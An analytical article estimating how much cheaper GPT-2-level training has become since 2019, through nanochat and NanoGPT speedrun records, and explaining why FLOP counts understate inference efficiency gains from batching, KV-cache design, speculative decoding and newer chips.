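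A direct test would be to train the same model twice on a current cluster, once with 2019 software and once with today's. Koch and colleagues compared their solvers this way. For AI the test would be expensive, and it might not produce a running time for the older software, which may not run on current chips or may be unable to divide a large model among thousands of them.

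## How much cheaper has it become to train a GPT-2-level model, in each unit?

Researchers can compare old and new training methods for a small model on a single machine. Most of this work concerns GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019 and whose largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. People who now train models to the same level publish their code and logs, so we can compare how FLOP, hours and dollars changed over the same seven years.

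### From $43,000 to $73

Andrej Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) compares OpenAI's original GPT-2 training run with a run of nanochat, his compact program for training language models. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices. At $8 an hour per device, that cost about $43,000. The nanochat run took 3.04 hours on a machine with eight H100s and cost $73, at about $24 an hour for the machine. Karpathy took the 2019 figures second-hand from a Reddit thread and a Hugging Face page.

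Performance here means CORE, a combined score on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 scores 0.2565 and the nanochat model scored 0.2585.

The nanochat run used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, according to the log printed in nanochat's *Leaderboard*. GPT-2's total is uncertain because OpenAI did not report how many passes the run made through its training data, which Epoch AI estimates at about 10.7 billion tokens. Of the papers Epoch AI consulted, one gives 12 passes, based on communication with GPT-2's developers, and another gives 20 or 100. Epoch AI chose 20, and Gundlach uses 10 in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, GPT-2 needed 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for 10 passes or 1.9 × 10²¹ for 20.

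| | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 9.6 × 10²⁰ to 1.9 × 10²¹ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 22–44× | 1.6–1.7× |
| Wall-clock time | 168 hours | 3.04 hours | 55× | 1.8× |
| Device-hours | 5,376 | 24.3 | 221× | 2.2× |
| Dollars | $43,008 | $73 | 589× | 2.5× |

The gain in device-hours is four times the gain in wall-clock time because nanochat used a quarter as many devices. The gain in dollars is 2.7 times the gain in device-hours because an H100 rents for about $3 an hour, compared with $8 for the older device.

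Wall-clock time improved the least of the three because the new machine has a lower peak speed. Gundlach gives a peak of about 420 trillion FLOP/s for a TPU v3 device, so OpenAI's 32 devices had a combined peak of 1.34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The eight H100s used for the nanochat run reach 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in BF16, or 59% of that, but the run still finished 55 times sooner.

The gain also depends on whether we count devices or chips. Karpathy calls the TPUs chips, but $8 was the price of a device containing four chips. The original run therefore used about 21,500 chip-hours, which makes the gain in chip-hours about 880×, more than the gain in dollars.

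### Where the 600× came from

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes roughly splits the 600× into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimisations such as faster kernels, and 8× from better data. The hardware figure assumes that peak FLOP/s per dollar grew 30% a year. He presents these as plausible numbers that multiply to 600, and says he did not check them in detail.

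The dollar gain is the product of the gains in FLOP, utilisation and hardware price-performance, so the nanochat log allows a partial check. A dollar an hour rented 52.5 trillion FLOP/s of peak throughput in 2019 (420/8) and 330 trillion in 2026 (989/3), a 6.3× gain that agrees with Byrnes. The nanochat run lasted 10,949 seconds, so each H100 averaged 494 trillion FLOP/s, or 50% utilisation. For GPT-2, dividing the estimated FLOP by the 32 devices' peak capacity over the run gives a utilisation of 12% with 10 passes and 24% with 20.

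| | Byrnes's split | Calculated, 10 passes | Calculated, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer FLOP | 40× (5 × 8) | 22× | 44× |
| Higher utilisation | 2.5× | 4.2× | 2.1× |
| Hardware price-performance | 6× | 6.3× | 6.3× |
| Total | 600× | 589× | 589× |

Byrnes's guess is close to the calculation with 20 passes. Changing the number of passes shifts part of the gain between the first two rows without changing the total. If OpenAI's run performed more operations than we think, its utilisation was also higher than we think, and later engineers could improve it less.

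Hardware changes may also have contributed to higher utilisation. Byrnes points out that GPUs have presumably become better suited to Transformers since 2019 in ways that peak FLOP/s per dollar does not measure.

Most of the reduction in FLOP came from training on fewer tokens. The nanochat run took 16,704 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 8.8 billion tokens in total. If GPT-2 made 10 passes over its training data, it processed 107 billion tokens, 12 times as many. The nanochat run also used 1.8 times fewer FLOP per token, partly because about 150 million of the model's parameters are "value embeddings", which it looks up in a table with almost no arithmetic. It also helps that three in every four layers let a token attend only to the 1,024 tokens before it.

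Byrnes and Gundlach disagree about why nanochat needed so much less text. Byrnes credits better data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, whereas nanochat learned from FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages. Since CORE tests knowledge and reasoning, Byrnes would be "shocked" if the better data had not played a major role.

Gundlach puts more weight on how developers use their data. GPT-2 was trained on the same text many times, and a larger dataset of the same quality, used once, would have improved it more per token. He suspects that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, gave a 2–4× gain. He also notes that FineWeb-Edu may resemble HellaSwag, one of the common tests, more than it resembles text in general, in which case some of the gain would disappear with a different measure of performance. The total FLOP gain is the same on either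 view, but someone who wants to exclude data from "algorithmic" progress would subtract very different amounts.

### Five more weeks of records

The $73 run was the first entry in a contest to reach GPT-2's score in the least time on eight H100s. By 9 March 2026, the record had fallen to 1.80 hours. At $24 an hour, a run of that length costs about $43, one-thousandth of the cost of training the original GPT-2.

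| Date (2026) | Main change | Hours | Speed-up over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | first entry | 3.04 | |
| 2 February | FP8 arithmetic | 2.91 | 1.04× |
| 5 February | larger batches | 2.76 | 1.05× |
| 3 March | new training data | 2.02 | 1.37× |
| 9 March | changes found by an AI program | 1.80 | 1.12× |

The largest gain came from replacing FineWeb-Edu with ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia. This supports Byrnes's view that data matters a lot, although Karpathy had already tried several other datasets and each made the results worse. The AI program behind the last record found its changes by experimenting without supervision on a 12-layer model, and they also worked on the 24-layer model.

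The FP8 record shows how a gain in time can look like a loss in FLOP. FP8 made each operation faster, which let Karpathy use a larger model, with 26 layers instead of 24. The settings imply that it had about 918 million parameters outside its embeddings, up from 730 million, and trained on 7.8 billion tokens instead of 8.8 billion. By the 6ND rule, the run needed 12% more FLOP than its predecessor, but it finished 4% sooner.

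The first and last records are easier to compare because both used 24 layers. Between them, the number of training tokens fell by a factor of 1.38 and running time by a factor of 1.69. If each token took the same number of FLOP, the remaining factor of about 1.2 came from performing more FLOP per second, probably in large part because of FP8.

A small improvement between records, such as 4%, could easily be luck if it rests on one run of each version. Karpathy ran the 3 March recipe seven times, and the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Three of the seven runs fell short of GPT-2's score, though the average was just above it.

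The dollar figure also depends on how one rents the machine. The project's page, *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), puts the cost of a two-hour run at $48, or about $15 on a "spot" machine, which the provider can take back at any time. The gain since 2019 is therefore 900× or 2,900×, though the larger figure compares a discounted price today with a full price in 2019.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, an older contest, shows almost two years of progress on the same type of machine. Jordan's *modded-nanogpt* sets the task, which is to train a network to a loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight H100s. That loss matches Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

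According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. The machine stayed the same, so chip-hours fell by the same factor, as did the dollar cost if rent is held constant. At $24 an hour, the cost fell from $18 to 57 cents.

A 31× gain in 22 months is about 6.6× a year, but AI research as a whole did not advance that fast. Much of the early progress came from adding techniques that researchers had already published since GPT-2. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from existing papers and software contributed 6.7×, adaptations of earlier work 3.0×, and ideas that contestants invented 1.6×. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention, the training algorithm Muon.

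Gundlach therefore treats the contest as repeating, in less time, the field's progress from 2019 to 2026. Over those seven years, the FLOP gain is 1.61× a year, compared with about 6.2× a year if measured from the contest's actual start. The lower rate is more useful for describing the field, but using it means assuming that the 2024 starting code was about as FLOP-efficient as OpenAI's 2019 code.

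The cost of the run excludes the cost of finding the improvements. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. Saving 1% of a 57-cent run is worth about half a cent, so contestants would need to repeat the run more than 400,000 times to recover the $2,500. The work can still pay off if the methods help with larger models, as Muon did when the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it.

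### Is the non-FLOP part only 1.1×?

The speedrun's logs record time but do not give FLOP for every entry. Gundlach asked two AI tools, Claude and Codex, to estimate the training tokens and FLOP of the record-setting runs from the published files. The estimated FLOP fell almost as much as the time. He concludes that non-FLOP improvements made training only about 1.1× faster, which implies a roughly 28× reduction in FLOP.

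The 1.1× figure is sensitive to errors in either gain because it is the ratio of two large, nearly equal gains. If the true FLOP gain were 20% smaller than estimated, the non-FLOP part would be 1.4×, and if it were 20% larger, the non-FLOP part would be 0.9×, which would mean the chips had become slower at carrying out the required operations.

Errors of that size are quite possible. METR describes a bug that an AI agent found, in which the compiled program had for months ignored window_size, the setting that limits how far back a token can attend. An estimate based on the code as written could therefore differ from what the chips did. Muon could also cause errors, because a count of 6 FLOP per parameter per token leaves out its extra matrix multiplications.

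Individual records also suggest that engineers achieved a non-FLOP gain of more than 1.1×. The 9% speed-up that Byrnes cites from a newer version of PyTorch would nearly account for a 1.1× gain by itself. Switching to FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for efficient attention, gave a further 30%, though part of that could be a FLOP gain if it let the model skip distant tokens. Other contestants fused kernels and improved memory access. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists an FP8 output layer and a more efficient way of exchanging updates between chips among the changes in place by mid-2025.

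If those gains were real and the total was still only 1.1×, other changes must have lowered throughput. One likely cause is skip connections, which carry results from one layer directly to a later one. They mostly add lists of numbers together, which takes few FLOP but a disproportionate amount of time because it is memory-bound. Gundlach also notes that the measured time includes preparing kernels and loading data, and this overhead becomes a larger share of the total as runs get shorter. The 1.1× is therefore best read as the net effect of improvements in speed and designs that save FLOP but are harder to run efficiently.

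Whatever the exact number, the non-FLOP part cannot have been very large, because the starting code was already fast. That code, llm.c, is Karpathy's implementation of GPT-2 training in C and CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. Willison (2024) describes a run that trained on 10 billion tokens in 90 minutes on eight A100s. By the 6ND rule, this took 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 55%. If the 45-minute version on H100s processed the same number of tokens, its utilisation was about 35%. Raising that to 100% would have made it 2.9 times faster, so at least 11× of the 31× must have come from fewer FLOP. (Moving all the arithmetic to FP8 would raise the limit, but the contestants appear to have used FP8 for only part of the model.)

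The non-FLOP gain might be larger in a contest with a less optimised starting point. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* introduces a similar competition for a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. On a single GPU, contestants cut the training time from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81× gain, while using 22 times fewer training datasets. The time per dataset therefore fell by a factor of about 3.7. Part of that reduction may come from model changes that lower the FLOP needed for each dataset, so 3.7× does not measure the non-FLOP gain.

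For future records, Gundlach recommends measuring FLOP and the amount of data instead of time, because fixed overheads will matter more and more. The speedrun already has a track that partly does this. According to Prime Intellect, an AI company, the track fixes the model, data and architecture, and contestants compete to use fewer training steps. The work per step is nearly constant, apart again from the training algorithm's own arithmetic, so using fewer steps reduces FLOP almost proportionally.

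### From the smallest GPT-2 to the largest

The speedrun covers only the smallest GPT-2, so its gains may not apply to the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Gundlach finds that the gains look similar at both sizes, though slightly larger at the small one. Jordan has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale. Karpathy took most of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun but found that some of them did not help his larger model.

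The speedrun also holds the data fixed, so Gundlach multiplies its gain of roughly 30× by another 10× for better data and better use of it. That gives 300× since 2019, or about 2.2× a year. This is closer to Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models in general, which Gundlach gives as 2.8× a year.

Judging by the nanochat log, 300× is far too high for the largest GPT-2. The FLOP gain there was 22–44×, including the change of data. Part of the discrepancy arises because Gundlach's 10× for data comes from the smallest GPT-2. His estimate for the largest is only 3–4×, which would reduce the product to about 100×, still more than twice what nanochat achieved in January. Nanochat is meant to be simple and to work at many sizes, so it may leave some possible savings unused. But the comparison suggests that multiplying gains from separate experiments can overstate the total. Similarly, the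 components tested in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* saved less together than their individual gains implied.

### The gains before 2024

llm.c already included fused kernels and FlashAttention, so the speedrun does not measure engineers' earlier gains from such methods. Gundlach estimates those gains from another Karpathy project, his 2024 reproduction of the largest GPT-2 model for $672.

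Gundlach starts from an original cost of $50,000, the top of the published range of $43,000–50,000. Hardware price-performance improved about 10×, which lowers the cost to $5,000. The new run also needed roughly a third of the FLOP, which lowers it to $1,667. The actual cost was lower still, and he attributes the remaining gap of "roughly 2.25×" to non-FLOP gains.

The printed 2.25× does not quite match 1,667/672, which is about 2.5. It follows if hardware improved by 11×, the figure in his appendix, instead of the rounded 10×.

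A larger problem is that the 11× improvement in price-performance relies on the H100's advertised peak speed with structured sparsity. Gundlach compares 420 trillion FLOP/s at $8 an hour for the TPU with 1,979 trillion at $3.44 an hour for the H100. Using the H100's dense peak of 989 trillion instead reduces the improvement to 5.5× and doubles the remaining gap to 4.5×.

The number of passes through GPT-2's data matters about as much. The table below assumes that the 2024 run trained on 30 billion tokens, the upper end of what Gundlach reports, and uses Epoch AI's estimate of the size of GPT-2's dataset:

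| Passes in 2019 | FLOP gain by 2024 | Remaining gap, sparse peak | Remaining gap, dense peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6× | 1.9× | 3.8× |
| 12 | 4.3× | 1.6× | 3.2× |
| 20 | 7.1× | 0.95× | 1.9× |

(The values for 10 passes are lower than 2.25× and 4.5× because Gundlach rounded the FLOP gain down to 3×.)

Gundlach rejects estimates as high as 20 passes because they would put non-FLOP progress below 1, which he calls nonsensical. The table shows that this problem comes from using the sparse peak. With the dense peak, 20 passes gives a plausible non-FLOP gain of 1.9×, so this is no longer a reason to prefer 10 passes.

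The gap remaining in the last column is the ratio of the two runs' utilisation. At $3.44 per chip-hour, $672 buys 195 chip-hours, which implies that the 2024 run used about 39% of the H100s' dense peak. The same calculation for 2019, assuming $50,000 and 10 passes, gives about 10%. Using $43,000 instead of $50,000 for the 2019 cost would lower every gap in the table by 14%.

A reasonable range for the non-FLOP gain from 2019 to 2024 is therefore about 2–4×, although Gundlach warns that the prices and the number of passes could easily be wrong by a factor of four. The nanochat comparison gives a similar range, 2.1–4.2×, but it is not independent evidence because it depends on the same uncertain number of passes.

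### 707× or 75×?

METR cites two estimates of the total gain since GPT-2's original training. The researcher Parker Whitfill estimates a 707× speed-up in wall-clock time on fixed hardware, including throughput gains from BF16 and FlashAttention. Gundlach estimates a cost reduction of about 75×. METR adds that both put the FLOP gain at around 1.6–1.7× a year.

If both researchers agree on FLOP, most of the disagreement must be about the rest. Dividing each total by seven years of FLOP gains gives an estimate of the non-FLOP part. This is an inference from METR's summary:

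| | Whitfill | Gundlach |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 707× | 75× |
| FLOP gain over seven years | 27–41× | 27–41× |
| Implied non-FLOP gain | 17–26× | 1.8–2.8× |

The implied figures fit what Gundlach says elsewhere. He puts non-FLOP gains at 2.25× before 2024 and 1.1× afterwards, which multiply to about 2.5×. Multiplying that by a FLOP gain of 30× gives 75×. He also reports that Whitfill found substantial non-FLOP improvements, though smaller than the FLOP gain. Using the H100's dense peak would raise Gundlach's total to about 150× and halve the ratio between the two totals, from 9.4 to 4.7.

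The most likely cause of the remaining difference is the starting point. If BF16 produces a gain on fixed hardware, the old software must be running in a slower format on the same modern chip. On an A100, BF16 has up to 16× the peak speed of the slower format. FlashAttention gave another 1.7–3.5× speedup on the small GPT-2, depending on which older program Dao and colleagues compared it with. Together these could easily account for a non-FLOP gain of 20×.

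Gundlach starts from the cost of the original run on the hardware of its day. The TPU v3 already multiplied numbers in BF16, so OpenAI did not need a later software improvement to get that speed. Switching from FP32 to BF16 greatly speeds up old code on a new GPU, but it may have contributed little to the fall in the cost of training GPT-2.

GPT-2's estimated utilisation supports this reading. If the original run used 12–24% of the TPUs' peak, better utilisation could have made it at most 4–8 times faster at the same precision. A non-FLOP gain of 17–26× from that starting point would need far fewer than 10 passes through the data, or a large contribution from number formats shorter than BF16.

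Costs support the same conclusion. If the largest GPT-2 had become 707 times faster to train on fixed hardware, and hardware price-performance had also improved 6.3×, training it would now cost about $10. Nanochat's March 2026 record cost about $43, even though it used better data. The two models differ in size, and nanochat's code is less heavily tuned than the speedrun's, so this does not refute Whitfill's figure for the comparison he made. But it does make 707× a poor guide to how far the cost of training has fallen for developers since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019.

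## Why does FLOP describe running a model less well than training one?

The GPT-2 comparisons concern training, in which a Transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once. When a trained model writes an answer, it must generate the tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or only about 2 FLOP per parameter, but the chip must read every parameter from main memory each time.

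A model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel, much like the forward pass in training. In decode, it generates the answer token by token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode. FLOP is therefore a fair guide to the cost of processing a long prompt but a poor one to the cost of writing a long answer.

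### One user on one chip

Suppose an H100 runs a model with 8 billion parameters in BF16 for a single user. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 16 GB. The two times per token are:

reading the parameters: 16 × 10⁹ bytes / (3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second) ≈ 4.8 milliseconds

arithmetic: 2 × 8 × 10⁹ FLOP / (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s) ≈ 0.016 milliseconds

The chip reads the parameters from memory and does the arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the speed. The user gets at most 209 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time. Storing the parameters in 8 bits would nearly double the speed, even on a chip with no faster 8-bit arithmetic, whereas FP8 doesn't speed up training on an A100.

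### Many users and the KV cache

Providers use the chip more efficiently by batching, or generating the next token for many users at once. The chip reads the parameters once per step regardless of the number of users, and each user adds only 0.016 milliseconds of arithmetic. Reading and arithmetic would take equally long at 295 users. This number matches the H100's break-even intensity because each user adds two FLOP per two-byte parameter, or one FLOP per byte.

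Batching makes a large difference in practice. Lambda, a cloud company, reported that eight B200 chips running Llama 3.1 8B produced 160,403 tokens per second in a benchmark without response deadlines, or about 20,000 per chip. A B200 serving a single user could produce at most 2,000 tokens per second, even with the parameters cut to 4 bits, because it reads 8 TB per second and must read all 4 GB of parameters for each token.

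The limit on batching is usually the stored context. Attention compares each new token with the keys and values of all earlier ones, and software keeps these in memory instead of recomputing them at every step. This store is called the KV cache. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of size 128. In a 16-bit format, one token therefore takes up

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

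where the first 2 stands for the key and the value, and the last for the bytes per number. A context of 8,000 tokens takes up 1.05 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so after storing the parameters it has room for about 60 such users, far fewer than 295.

More memory alone would still leave decode limited by memory reads rather than arithmetic. Each user has a separate cache, so batching users together does not reduce the time spent reading each cache. At 8,000 tokens, reading one user's cache takes 0.31 milliseconds, about 15 times as long as all the arithmetic for that user's next token.

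Long contexts make the problem worse. AI agents add to their context at each step of a task. In the agentic tasks of MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark of AI services, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to 200,000 by the 300th, according to NVIDIA (2026). At 200,000 tokens, a cache like Llama 3 8B's would take up 26 GB per user, more than the model itself. SemiAnalysis notes that such workloads force providers to move part of the cache to slower memory or to disk. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that the roofline model leaves out memory capacity. A system with too little memory can make poor use of both its arithmetic units and its bandwidth.

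A FLOP count can also make a saving look larger than it is. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, uses a mixture-of-experts design, which greatly reduces the FLOP per token. But different tokens use different parameters, so a large batch can require nearly all of them. Epoch AI's model of decoding assumes that the chips read all 500 GB of weights at every step.

### Using idle arithmetic units

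Decode leaves arithmetic units idle, so providers can use them for other work. In chunked prefill, the chips process parts of new prompts while they generate tokens for existing users. Epoch AI models this for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. For B users, prefill takes about B milliseconds, nearly all of it limited by arithmetic. Decode takes about 868 + 0.5B milliseconds, limited by memory. With 869 users, the two stages take 2.17 seconds one after the other but only 1.30 seconds if they overlap perfectly, a 1.67× speedup with no change in the FLOP required.

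Actual gains are smaller because chunking adds memory traffic. *How fast can an LLM go?* gives the example of an 8,192-token prompt split into chunks of 1,024 tokens, where the chip has to fetch the first chunk's keys and values seven times.

Speculative decoding saves time by performing more operations. A small draft model proposes the next k tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. Each pass therefore yields between 1 and k + 1 tokens.

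Suppose the large model accepts each proposal with probability a, independently of the others. It keeps the second proposal only if it accepts the first two, which has probability a², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With four proposed tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, each pass of the large model yields an average of (1 − 0.8⁵) / 0.2, or about 3.36 tokens. The large model processes five positions to produce them, so its FLOP per token rise by a factor of 5/3.36, or about 1.5.

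For the single user on an H100, a pass still takes about 4.8 milliseconds, because the chip reads the large model's parameters once and the arithmetic for five positions takes only 0.08 milliseconds. If the draft model is one-sixteenth the size of the large one, its four proposals add 1.2 milliseconds, and the time per token falls from 4.8 to 1.8 milliseconds. Efficiency rises to 2.7 times its previous level when measured in time, but falls to 0.64 times that level when measured in FLOP, counting the draft model's operations.

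Proposing eight tokens at a time would yield 4.3 tokens per pass but raise the large model's FLOP per token to 2.1 times the original. With a 50% acceptance rate, four proposals would yield only 1.9 tokens per pass, at 2.6 times the original FLOP per token.

Epoch AI estimates that the best current implementations of speculative decoding speed up decode by about 3× at a fixed batch size. The overall gain is 1.6–2× because the method doesn't speed up prefill. Speculative decoding can also slow a system down. When the batch is so large that arithmetic limits the speed, processing five positions takes five times as long as processing one but yields only 3.4 tokens, so throughput falls by a third. The FLOP count rises by the same factor whether the method speeds up decode or slows it down.

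### Shrinking the cache

Other improvements reduce the size of the KV cache. In ordinary attention, each head has its own keys and values. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one set. Llama 3 8B uses a compromise, with 32 heads sharing 8 sets. The table shows what each design would allow on one H100 with a context of 8,000 tokens, assuming that the chip achieves its full bandwidth:

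| Sets of keys and values per layer | Cache per user | Users that fit | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (ordinary attention) | 4.2 GB | 15 | 640 |
| 8 (Llama 3 8B) | 1.05 GB | 60 | 2,550 |
| 1 (multi-query attention) | 0.13 GB | 480 | 20,400 |

Each user gets about 42 tokens per second in all three cases, because the chip reads nearly its whole memory at every step. Total throughput rises 32-fold from the first row to the last, but the FLOP per token hardly change, because each attention head still compares its query with every earlier token.

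These figures are upper limits. *How fast can an LLM go?* compares similar calculations with benchmark results and finds that most systems reach 20–50% of the theoretical performance. Epoch AI fitted its own model to 111 test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also reflects time spent on communication between chips.

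A measure based on training would show no benefit from multi-query attention. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes experiments that measured how much training compute various improvements saved on a small version of GPT-2. The gain from multi-query attention was 1×, meaning no saving.

Latent attention, which Kimi K2.6 uses, looks even worse in a FLOP count. It stores one compressed list of numbers per token instead of full keys and values. During decode, the model computes attention directly on these lists, which are longer than an ordinary head's keys. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly quadruples the FLOP for attention. In return, the cache for an 8,000-token context takes up only 280 MB. Llama 3 8B, a far smaller model, needs nearly four times as much, although half of that difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption of an 8-bit cache for Kimi.

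Providers can also keep old caches for reuse. An agent sends much the same context again at each step, and the system must repeat the prefill if it has discarded the cache. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius that ran 512 coding sessions at a time on eight B300 chips. With only the chips' own memory, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier work. Adding shared flash storage for caches raised output per chip-hour 3.7×. Avoiding all the repeated work would have cut the FLOP for prefill by a factor of at most 2.5, so fewer operations cannot explain the whole gain. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it had an interest in the result.

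### The Inference Performance Index

Peak FLOP/s has the same weakness when used to measure chip performance. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index rates each chip by how much of a fixed agentic workload it could serve, relative to one GB300.

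By this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, according to Nexithon Technologies, although its 8-bit peak throughput is only 2.5 times as high. Capacity depends heavily on the links between chips. A GB300 in a rack that connects 72 chips has about 1.9 times the capacity of a same-generation B300 in a group of eight.

A factor of 25 is plausible even though the GB300 has only 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth and 3.6 times its memory, because the model's parameters take up memory before any user's cache does. Kimi K2.6 would leave 140 GB free of the 640 GB on eight H100s, or 17.5 GB per chip. On a rack of 72 GB300s, which has 20.7 TB, it would leave about 280 GB free per chip, 16 times as much. Spreading the model over more H100s would narrow the gap, but the chips would then have to communicate over slower links between servers. This rough calculation, which is not the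 Index's method, shows that capacity can grow much faster than any single specification.

A benchmark of coding agents also points to a large difference. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that each GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once, about 41 times as many as the 1.4 that each H200 supported. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the gap between the GB300 and the H100 might be wider. The benchmark compared complete systems, so some of the difference could come from software or number formats rather than the chips.

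Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the Index with chip sales data and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit compute capacity grew only 2.6×. Inference capacity per unit of peak throughput therefore grew about 1.8× (4.6/2.6).

The estimate depends on how inference capacity is modeled. In May 2026, Epoch AI had projected that capacity would grow 3.4× a year, based on growth of 3.4× in compute and 4.1× in memory bandwidth. That projection left out memory capacity and the number of chips linked together, which may be why it was lower than this estimate.

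### Deflating costs by FLOP per dollar

Analysts who want to know how much algorithms have reduced the cost of inference have to remove the effect of better hardware. A common way is to divide the fall in cost by the growth in peak FLOP/s per dollar:

estimated algorithmic gain = fall in cost / growth in hardware price-performance

If chips' inference capacity has grown faster than their peak throughput, this method counts the difference as algorithmic progress. Suppose the cost of running a model of a given quality falls 10× in a year, while FLOP/s per dollar grows 1.4×. Dividing the first by the second gives an estimated algorithmic gain of 7.1×. If inference capacity per unit of peak throughput also grew 1.8×, as Li's figures imply for agentic work, the hardware improved 2.5× per dollar and the algorithmic gain was only 4×.

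The error can be larger when a provider replaces old chips with new ones. Suppose a GB300 has 2.5 times the FLOP/s of an H100 and rents for 2.5 times as much. FLOP/s per dollar would be the same for both, so an analyst would see no hardware progress. But if the GB300 can do 25 times as much work in the same time, the cost of an agentic task would fall 10×, and the analyst would attribute the whole drop to algorithms.

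However, the Index is the right deflator for only some services. Short prompts need little cache, and prefill depends mainly on arithmetic, so the adjustment should be smaller for a service that summarises documents than for one that runs coding agents. The workload also favours recent chips, because few developers would have designed such large models and long contexts if only H100s had been available. Similarly, many recent SAT problems were too large for the 1999 computer.

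### Speed for each user or a low cost per token

Even on one chip with one model, inference has no single cost. Larger batches reduce the cost per token but make each user wait longer. For Llama 3 8B on an H100 that rents for $3 an hour, with 8,000-token contexts and full bandwidth, the costs of decode are:

| Users at once | Time per step (milliseconds) | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users | Cost per million tokens |
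|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 196 | 196 | $4.24 |
| 16 | 9.8 | 102 | 1,640 | $0.51 |
| 60 | 23.6 | 42 | 2,550 | $0.33 |

FLOP per token is the same in every row, but the cost varies 13-fold. The cost of inference is a curve rather than a single number, and the provider chooses a point on it.

An improvement can also shift some parts of the curve more than others. Storing the parameters in 8 bits would make each step 1.9 times faster with one user but only 1.1 times faster with 60, because with 60 users most of what the chip reads at each step is cache. An estimate of an efficiency gain for inference therefore has to specify the speed per user as well as the level of performance.

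The same trade-off appears in large systems. Nexithon Technologies gives two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin machines in MLPerf Endpoints. With 5 requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests at a time, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, but only 32 per user, and the first token took more than 9 seconds for a tenth of requests. If both tests used the same number of chips, each token cost 61 times as much with 5 requests as with 1,536.

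Comparisons between chips also depend on the chosen speed. NVIDIA compared Vera Rubin with the GB300 on the model Kimi K3, requiring an average of at least 50 tokens per second per user. The Vera Rubin system, whose results were provisional, produced 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt and 28 times as many per chip. At that speed, 48 GB300s were handling only 48 requests at once. They could probably serve many more at a lower speed, which might narrow the gap.

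The best chip for a given budget may not be the fastest. According to Amazon guidance cited by Nexithon Technologies, an H200 has about 3.8 times the throughput of Nvidia's small L4 chip at 3.5 times the cost, while an L40S has 2.5 times the throughput at 1.7 times the cost. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agentic inference, states that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same", and reports speed, cost and accuracy together instead of ranking chips by a single score.

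A provider that has promised its users a certain speed can measure "goodput", the number of requests per second that meet every time limit. Goodput can fall while total throughput is still rising, because an overloaded system finishes more requests but many of them late. Better scheduling can raise goodput without changing the model. Nexithon Technologies cites TaiChi, which achieved up to 40% more goodput than the best existing arrangements. TaiChi adjusts how chips divide prefill and decode.

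## How much of the fall in AI prices is due to better algorithms?

Providers rarely publish what it costs them to run a model, but they publish their prices, and the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen very fast. Several researchers have used these prices to estimate how quickly inference algorithms are improving. They first have to remove the effects of everything else that changes prices.

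### What a price contains

The dollar formula for training also works for inference, with one more factor. If a task takes C FLOP and the provider charges M times what the computation costs, then

price per task = M × C × r / (3,600 × P × U)

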